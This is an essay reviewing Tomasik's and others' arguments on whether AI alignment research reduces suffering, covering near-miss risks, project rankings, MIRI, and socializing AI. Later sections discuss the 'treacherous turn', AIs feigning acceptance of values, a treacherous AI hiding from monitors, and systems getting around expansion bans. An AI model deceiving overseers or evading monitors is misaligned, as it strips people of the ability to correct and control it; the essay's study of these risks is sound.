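Tomasik compares the risk of a near miss to the Laffer curve in economics, on which a tax raises no money at a rate of zero or at a rate so high that nobody works. Without alignment research, AI would not be designed to follow human values, so it could not narrowly miss them. Nor would it miss them if the research were perfect. The risk is highest somewhere in between, so whether more research raises or lowers it depends on which side of the peak we are on.

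The reasoning about the two ends is sound, but it doesn't establish where the peak is or how high it gets. The curve could be almost flat. The curve also represents alignment research as a single quantity, although a year spent catching reversed signs would affect the risk very differently from a year describing human values in more detail. And it shows only the risk from near misses, not the other kinds of suffering that both aligned and unaligned AI might cause.

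### One in a million

Tomasik also made a rough calculation of whether giving an AI a concern for suffering would do more harm than good. Let M be the most suffering that anyone could physically create, and suppose that the future would otherwise contain a fraction d of it. Suppose also that an AI with a concern for suffering would prevent all of it, except that with probability p its sign flips and it creates M. Expected suffering is then:

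- without the concern: dM
- with the concern: pM

The concern makes things worse on average whenever p, the chance of SignFlip, is greater than d. Tomasik suggests one in a million as an example of d, in which case a chance of SignFlip above one in a million would outweigh the benefit.

This is a problem for people who want less of something that is already rare compared with how much of it there could be. If a plan to maximize paperclips ends up minimizing them, the world loses only the few paperclips it would have had. But if a plan to minimize suffering ends up maximizing it, suffering could increase a millionfold.

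The result depends heavily on its assumptions. The value of d is illustrative, and if the future would contain 1 percent of the maximum anyway, the probability of SignFlip would have to exceed 1 percent to outweigh the benefit. The calculation also assumes that the error produces the worst possible outcome. If a more realistic error produced a thousandth of M, its probability would have to exceed one in a thousand. But if a concern for suffering prevented only half of the suffering when it worked, the threshold would fall by about half.

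A more serious problem is that Tomasik's calculation attributes the entire disaster to the concern for suffering. An AI built to follow ordinary human values would already have a strong dislike of pain, so a flipped sign would make it a torturer whether or not anyone had added more concern for suffering. Tomasik makes a similar point when he notes that a view that counts only suffering has the same worst outcome as one that counts happiness and suffering equally. His calculation is therefore much more useful for choosing between a humanlike AI and a completely alien one than for deciding whether to add compassion to an AI that already has human values.

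Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and has no settled opinion on what it implies. He thinks concern for suffering is quite valuable, at least among people who might research these questions, but he is less sure about writing it explicitly into an AI.

He also doubts that near misses would be worse overall than other outcomes. An AI that created disturbed minds might still understand human values well enough to avoid the worst agonies, such as being eaten alive, whereas a paperclip maximizer's goals would not rule out simulating them. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand what consciousness is and create much less of it than a fully aligned AI would. Tomasik mainly fears the small set of errors resembling SignFlip, which could be terrible enough to matter even if they were very unlikely.

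### Would a humane future relieve more suffering than it caused?

Sotala and Gloor are more hopeful about human values, partly because they consider what might happen if no superintelligence took charge. Competition could force people to give up things they care about. They cite Bostrom's example of a world of uploaded human minds that work constantly. If anxious minds turned out to be more productive than happy ones, employers who used happy minds would go out of business. A superintelligence with good values could stop this.

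Such a world doesn't clearly fit either of Tomasik's two columns. Human groups might control each AI in it without anyone controlling the overall result. It would count as controlled AI by his definition but have few of the benefits one might expect from human control.

Sotala and Gloor also report reasons to expect things to go well without a superintelligence in charge. One is that people are usually lazy rather than evil, so they will stop farming animals cruelly once growing meat from cells is cheaper. Another, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is that if advanced civilizations build computers to produce as much pleasure or as much pain as possible, even a slight preference for kindness would lead to more pleasure than pain overall. Shulman's argument should reassure people who weigh pleasure and pain equally, but it is less reassuring to suffering reducers because there would still be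 an astronomical amount of pain.

They conclude that research on aligning AI with human values will probably reduce s-risks, because most people don't want such outcomes. But they warn that "small changes to a recipe for utopia" could produce far more suffering than an AI with completely alien goals. Their optimism depends on the research succeeding fully, or at least failing in a harmless way, and on what people's values really are. They note that some Victorians opposed anesthesia in childbirth because it might cause improper dreams. An AI that faithfully adopted those people's values could leave women in pain.

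Anthony DiGiovanni, who defends suffering-focused views, doubts that human descendants would relieve more suffering than they caused. He was replying to Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who argued that preventing human extinction is good in expectation, partly because future people might rescue suffering creatures on other planets. They assumed that future people would devote 40 times as many resources to goals we would endorse after reflection as to goals directly opposed to them. DiGiovanni thinks 10 to 1 is the most one should assume, because people who like life and want to spread it will also spread suffering. The lower ratio is enough to reverse Brauner and Grosse-Holz's result.

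Tomasik makes a similar argument about wild animals. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that humans will spread or simulate wildlife on the scale of a million Earths, this adds, on average, one more Earth's worth of wild-animal suffering. Human survival would then be worse for wild animals than human extinction, unless people removed practically all such suffering on Earth. But the probability is a guess, and the argument works only for someone willing to let a tiny chance of a huge outcome decide the matter.

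DiGiovanni also gives a test for people who expect human expansion into space to be bad. If humans die out, something else might colonize space with probability p and cause x times as much suffering as humans would have. Human survival then reduces suffering only if x is greater than 1/p. If p is one-half, the replacement would have to cause more than twice as much suffering as humans. Tomasik thinks almost any advanced AI would colonize space, so p should be close to 1 when AI itself causes the extinction, and the AI would only have to cause slightly more suffering than humans. Tomasik's totals make x about 0.92, which is slightly too low for human survival to reduce suffering. DiGiovanni cites Tomasik's essay when he suggests, very tentatively, that unaligned AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans. This fits Tomasik's totals better than it fits his later sentence.

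Tomasik has put the chance that human-inspired colonization would cause more suffering than it prevents at 72 percent. This is compatible with his slight preference for human control, because he expects an uncontrolled AI to colonize space too. Stafforini puts the chance that human-inspired colonization would cause "net suffering" at only 10 percent, but he takes the term to mean more suffering than happiness. He is virtually certain that colonization would increase total suffering, so he and Tomasik disagree less about the human future than their percentages suggest. They disagree mainly about whether a rogue AI would create minds that suffer.

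In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, Jon Leighton and David Veldran (2026) draw attention to AI that escapes human control but keeps current human values. They argue that aligning AI with these values "would not amount to genuine moral alignment", because societies don't give enough priority to preventing suffering. Such an AI might expand factory farming, spread wild animals to other planets or create digital minds that suffer as a by-product. It could also make current attitudes permanent, so people couldn't improve them.

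Factory farming is good evidence for their concern. People slaughtered about 68 billion animals for food in 2012, although few of them wanted animals to suffer. An AI that learned from what people do would conclude that such suffering is acceptable, while one that learned from what people say they value might not. Leighton and Veldran also list many ways in which humans could misuse AI that they do control, from repressive surveillance to biological weapons. They still call for responsible human control, but want preventing suffering to be a much higher priority. Because they don't rank the dangers by size or probability, we can't tell from their list which column of Tomasik's table is worse. But the list does suggest that the amount of suffering in the human column depends less on whether people keep control than on whether they come to care about animals and digital minds before AI makes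 their values hard to change.

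## Should people who want to reduce suffering support AI alignment research?

Tomasik thinks people who want to reduce suffering should help alignment research when they can but spend most of their effort on other questions. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he scores eight kinds of project and calls the scores rough, subjective guesses.

| Project | Score out of 10 |
|---|---:|
| Research on whether controlled or uncontrolled AI causes more suffering | 10 |
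| AI safety work aimed at preventing suffering | 10 |
| AI control and value loading (giving an AI the intended values) | 4 |
| Research on the economics and politics of an AI takeoff | 3 |
| Promoting cooperation on AI values | 2 |
| Safer brain emulation | 2 |
| Influencing the values of those likely to control AI | 2 |
| Promoting a single dominant power | 1 |

### Why research scores ten and control scores four

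Tomasik gives the highest possible score to research on whether controlled or uncontrolled AI would cause more suffering, and he lists no cons. So much else depends on the answer. If controlled AI would cause more suffering, then work on control does harm. He says that none of the big names in AI safety had studied the question, because preventing suffering wasn't their main priority.

His later estimate, a 52 percent chance that control is better, helps explain the high score. Suppose (the example isn't Tomasik's) that a control project prevents one unit of suffering if controlled AI is better and adds one unit if it is worse. At 52 percent, the project prevents 0.04 units on average. Someone who knew which was better would go ahead only if the project helped, and would prevent 0.52 units on average. Even weak evidence would be useful. If research were equally likely to move the probability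 to 60 percent or to 44 percent, suffering reducers could continue in the first case and stop in the second, and would prevent 0.1 units on average.

Tomasik could have listed the drawback that the research might not change the estimate at all. His own estimate is still close to even.

Tomasik rated work on controlling AI a four because he thought controlled AI was more likely to be good than bad, and because few people were working on it. But he expected the work to eventually attract huge investment, since almost everyone has a reason to want AI under control, including people who don't care about suffering. He thought suffering reducers might achieve more by working on problems that nobody else would take up.

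Tomasik gave several of the lower scores for similar reasons. Economists and political scientists would probably study an AI takeoff anyway. Cooperation on values would be very good, but he thought groups were more likely to push for their own agendas. His ideal for such cooperation was Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", in which an AI acts on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. He also thought it uncooperative for suffering reducers to lobby for their own values among the people likely to control AI. A single dominant power would reduce the risk of war between AIs, but helping the leading project extend its lead could worsen an arms race.

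Brain emulation means copying a person's brain into software that thinks as the person did. Tomasik finds the case for making it safe clearer than the case for controlling AI. Uncontrolled AI might turn out less bad than expected if its only goal were to minimize something, or if it never left Earth. Emulations are unlikely to fit either description, because they would be enough like people to seek some things as well as avoid others, and would usually want to colonize space. They might also survive an engineered disease that killed everyone else, so a reckless race to build them would be less likely to end in extinction. He therefore expects such a race to cause more suffering than a careful transition.

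Emulation safety still scores only two, partly because Tomasik thought AI built from scratch was slightly more likely to arrive first. Emulation also depends mostly on predictable engineering, which makes early preparation less urgent. And its problem of values might be easy to solve by copying people who already have good values.

### Designs meant to fail safely

The other ten goes to safety work aimed mainly at preventing suffering, which Tomasik thought only his own institute was doing. One approach is to design AI so that the result would be less terrible if humans lost control.

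For example, designers could try to keep an AI from colonizing space. They could also favor minimizers over maximizers, and simple goals over complicated ones, since complicated goals might require more suffering subroutines.

The amount of resources a goal requires also matters, though the considerations conflict. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible has a reason to limit its research, because any resources it uses for research can't go toward paperclips. An AI that wants only one paperclip on every planet could achieve this with few resources and spend the rest checking its work, perhaps by running simulations full of minds. On the other hand, the first AI would want new universes to fill with paperclips, while the second might prefer fewer planets. The second would also be easier to bargain with, because others could give it what it wanted using few resources.

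Tomasik also imagines telling an AI to become 70 percent sure that it has made one paperclip and then to shut down its plans for space. This might cause little suffering, unless the AI was extremely scrupulous about whether the object was really a paperclip.

Tomasik raises a serious objection to trying to stop AIs from colonizing space. If designers can do that, they can probably control an AI altogether, because the two problems look about equally hard. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to expand, so a ban on expansion would have to withstand a very capable system looking for ways around it. The objection is weaker against designs that give the AI a goal that doesn't call for expansion, because an AI has no reason to get around its own goal. But designers would still have to get the AI to adopt that goal, which is a large part of the control problem.

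These designs could also be unpopular. Tomasik guesses that if an AI were going to kill everyone, most AI scientists would want it to at least spread life into space and build something intricate there, whereas he would rather it did neither.

### Disagreement about alignment itself

Lukas Gloor, who wrote the 2017 paper on s-risks with Kaj Sotala, makes a stronger case for alignment. In 2018 he argued that alignment work is probably good from the perspective of people who mainly want to avoid bad outcomes, and especially good if researchers take precautions. Like Tomasik, he was much less keen on preventing other causes of extinction, because survivors might spread suffering through space, whereas a misaligned AI might colonize space even if humans died out. This argument won't persuade anyone who agrees with Stafforini that an uncontrolled AI would probably create no suffering.

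Participants in a 2021 online discussion, *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks*, disagreed about the same point. One worried that a partly aligned AI would be more likely to create astronomical numbers of sentient beings, and suggested that human extinction might remove an interest in sentience that could otherwise backfire. Another, steve2152, expected safety work to reduce s-risks on balance but didn't claim to have a watertight argument. The near-miss problem makes such an argument hard to construct.

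Vinding doubts that altruists should focus so narrowly on technical safety, because the outcome also depends on the values and institutions of the people in control. Tomasik would agree that values matter, but he gave work on them a low score because he thought it uncooperative. Persuading the public to care about animals and digital minds is easier to defend as cooperative than lobbying the few people who might end up in charge.

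### The assessment of MIRI

Tomasik closely examined one safety organisation, MIRI. Its mission was to develop formal tools for designing and analyzing general-purpose AI, as quoted in EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In practice, MIRI published mathematics, much of it on logic and provability, that AI developers rarely used.

Tomasik liked that MIRI studied full AGI, the kind of system that would colonize space, rather than cruder machines. He also thought MIRI's theoretical work was neglected, since most AGI researchers were engineers, and pointed out that abstract theory can have practical value. Auction theory, for instance, has earned governments billions of dollars. Although MIRI's values were more conventional than his, he thought it was open to compromises that would benefit many value systems, including his own.

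Tomasik's main doubt was whether humans could prove real AGI safe, because he expected it to be too big and complicated. Programmers sometimes prove that a critical component is correct, but they don't do this for most software. He sided with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who argued that a highly intelligent system with realistic computing power would have to be somewhat unpredictable. Tomasik would have put more resources than MIRI did into "hacky, approximate solutions". He preferred methods with a decent chance of avoiding terrible outcomes to methods that aimed for the best possible outcome.

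Yudkowsky replied that approximate methods make it too easy to fool yourself. If someone suggests that a machine-learning algorithm might produce safe behavior, nobody can show that the suggestion is wrong. If researchers instead assume unlimited computing power, they can make an idea simple enough to write on a whiteboard, where a colleague can point out any mistake.

Some formal work is worthwhile because an idea that fails even with unlimited computing power is unlikely to succeed with less. But an idea can work in theory and have little relevance to the systems people build, since nobody can reduce what today's large neural networks have learned to a short set of equations. Experiments on real systems can also prove a vague suggestion wrong, as long as the system isn't hiding anything.

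Tomasik changed his mind about MIRI more than once. In *My Donations Past and Present*, on Reducing Suffering, he recalls donating to it in 2009 to fund research on a topic related to suffering. In 2010 he began to worry that a paperclip maximizer might be better for suffering reducers than a friendly AI, and he went back to supporting Vegan Outreach, which promotes vegetarianism. By 2014 he endorsed MIRI again and rated its impact "very positive with high variance", though he still said it was unclear whether a friendly AI was better than a paperclip maximizer.

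Other suffering reducers came to a similar view. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Donation Recommendations 2018* advised donors who wanted to reduce s-risks and preferred a specific organisation to a fund to give to MIRI.

MIRI has since changed so much that the old assessment hardly applies. It adopted a policy of keeping its research private by default in late 2018, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. This made it harder for outsiders to find the mistakes that Yudkowsky wanted people to find. By 2024, MIRI had put policy, communications and technical governance ahead of alignment research, and aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In a later fundraising appeal, MIRI said that donors had paid for alignment publications in the past and, more recently, for a governance team and a book.

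MIRI's researchers explain the urgency in *The Problem*. They expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. They would also be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still 20 years away, whereas Tomasik expected a much longer wait.

MIRI still cares about full AGI, but Tomasik's argument about neglected theory no longer supports giving it money. A donor now has to decide whether halting AGI development would reduce suffering. On Tomasik's assumptions, a permanent halt might, because it would also prevent AI from colonizing space. A temporary halt would mainly delay AGI, and its value would depend on how people used the extra time. Tomasik thought slower progress would probably be beneficial, but he doubted that governments could fully control AGI development. Vinding thinks it is highly uncertain whether any realistic pause would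 be good, whether judged by suffering-focused values or by nearly any other impartial values.

### Teaching values to a weak AI

Tomasik's preferred alternative to proofs was to "socialize" AI, that is, to raise it to care about its society's values even when nobody controls it. Children learn right from wrong largely by generalizing from many examples of what adults approve and disapprove of. He suggested that an AI could learn from databases of moral judgments, from rewards and punishments, or by working out people's goals from their behavior. He expected a combination of methods to work best.

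A well-known objection is that an AI will take any lesson too literally. When the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed an AI that would try to increase the number of happy human faces, Yudkowsky replied that it would cover everything it could reach with tiny molecular smileys. Tomasik answered that a sensible designer would use smiles as one signal among many, so that the AI would learn why people smile and pursue that. He thought such stories wrongly assume that the AI is already superintelligent when it starts learning. He compared this to teaching toddlers right from wrong, which would be very dangerous if they had superpowers, but they don't, and parents can correct their mistakes.

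The lessons have to start while the machine is weak, because a machine at or above human level might resist new values or pretend to accept them. In a hard takeoff there might be no time to finish. Tomasik thought this was one reason MIRI hadn't adopted this approach. Another was that Yudkowsky wanted goals that would stay fixed as an AI rewrote itself, and human goals change over time.

Socializing AIs also passes on a society's faults. In one of Tomasik's imaginary timelines, armies raise AIs to be loyal to their countries. The AIs on the winning side later settle the galaxy, with no concern for the animals and robots that suffer along the way.

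Another problem is what Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. Good behavior in a test is therefore weak evidence that an AI means well, because a hostile AI that was waiting for its chance would also pass. Tomasik thought this might be the biggest challenge for his approach, even in a soft takeoff. He wrote that the turn could follow a minor update, or happen just because the AI had spent enough time thinking about its situation or had read his essay.

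Tomasik considered having several AIs of different designs watch one another, so that the honest majority could expose a traitor. He had low hopes for this, because the AIs would be hard to keep at the same level and the first developers probably wouldn't pay for it. Simpler monitoring software seemed more realistic to him, but a treacherous AI would prioritize hiding from the monitors. He concluded that researchers would also need to understand how a system works inside.

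Anthropic now does something close to socializing its Claude models. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, which it uses to train them. The document replaces a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety, which here means not undermining appropriate human oversight, ahead of ethics. Anthropic says this is because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values.

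Tomasik hoped that an AI with good values would behave well without control, whereas Anthropic wants its model to accept control in case training went wrong. This is a sensible precaution against a mistake in training, but a weaker one against a treacherous turn, since a model could pretend to accept oversight as easily as pretend to be kind. Anthropic also has less room for error than Tomasik imagined, because its models can already do many hours of skilled human work.

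### The timetable

Tomasik thought suffering reducers should first spend 5 to 10 years deciding whether they wanted human-controlled AGI at all. If they did, they would spend another 5 to 10 years building contacts with academics and developers, then 10 to 20 years lobbying for safety funding. After that, he expected the movement to grow by itself over several decades. The stages could overlap, but if they ran one after another from 2014, the lobbying would end between 2034 and 2054.

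Tomasik advised against confronting AI developers. Most of them didn't want uncontrolled AI either, and he thought they were the allies safety researchers needed most. He would not lobby for restrictions on their work, at least in the short term. He was also wary of talking to military leaders, because if armies decided to race for AGI, funding for unsafe research might grow by a factor of 10 or even 100.

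Other people acted before suffering reducers had settled the first question. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* describes a tiny field in which MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year. In 2019, according to Timelines Wiki, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology started with a five-year grant of $55 million, or $11 million a year, more than five times the two older budgets combined. Political action also began early, and MIRI now campaigns for the kind of restriction that Tomasik advised people not to seek at first.

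Someone who wants to reduce suffering and decided today that control was harmful could do little to stop alignment research, because so many other people want it. The question still matters for choosing which kinds of alignment research to support. For example, someone worried about near misses could fund work on catching reversed goals.

In the meantime, Tomasik advised suffering reducers to work mainly on questions specific to suffering and to direct money to AGI safety when opportunities arose. He thought several times as many brilliant altruists were already working on AGI safety as on far-future suffering. But he also saw safety as a "nicer" choice because people with many different values could support it.

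### Where the money went

In June 2022 Tomasik added a note to *My Donation Recommendations* (2014). For reducing suffering in the long-run future, he ranked the Center for Reducing Suffering first, closely followed by the Center on Long-Term Risk. He advises both, and put the former ahead because it needed funding more. Tomasik's website also lists both, but not MIRI, among the organisations doing important work.

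Tomasik planned to give his own money to animal welfare. He wrote that work on the far future can feel very abstract and that it is hard to know whether it does more good than harm. He also wrote that he did not want to feel he might be wasting his life on "excessive speculation".

A calculation in another online discussion, *Seeking Estimates for P(Hell)*, shows how speculative such work can get. A commenter who prioritizes preventing suffering assumes that a future AI could run 10³⁰ human minds for 10¹⁰ years, that a "hell" would use a fraction 10⁻¹⁵ of that capacity, and that MIRI has a 10⁻⁷ chance of preventing it. Multiplying these gives 10¹⁸ years of hell prevented. If MIRI spent $1 billion over its entire existence, each dollar would prevent a billion years of hell.

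The commenter says this figure needs heavy discounts and gives a 30 percent chance that MIRI does more harm than good, but the multiplication leaves out that harm. With a 70 percent chance of good, MIRI would be harmful on average if the possible harm were more than about 2.3 times the possible benefit, and nobody knows whether the harm is that large. Tomasik doubts that most charities differ in expected value by more than a factor of a few hundred, partly because every charity has side effects that are hard to trace.

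Tomasik's favorite charity in 2022 was the Humane Slaughter Association, which works to make the killing of farmed animals less painful. *Why I support the Humane Slaughter Association* (Tomasik 2015) conservatively estimates that the charity may have prevented one painful fish death per $50 donated.
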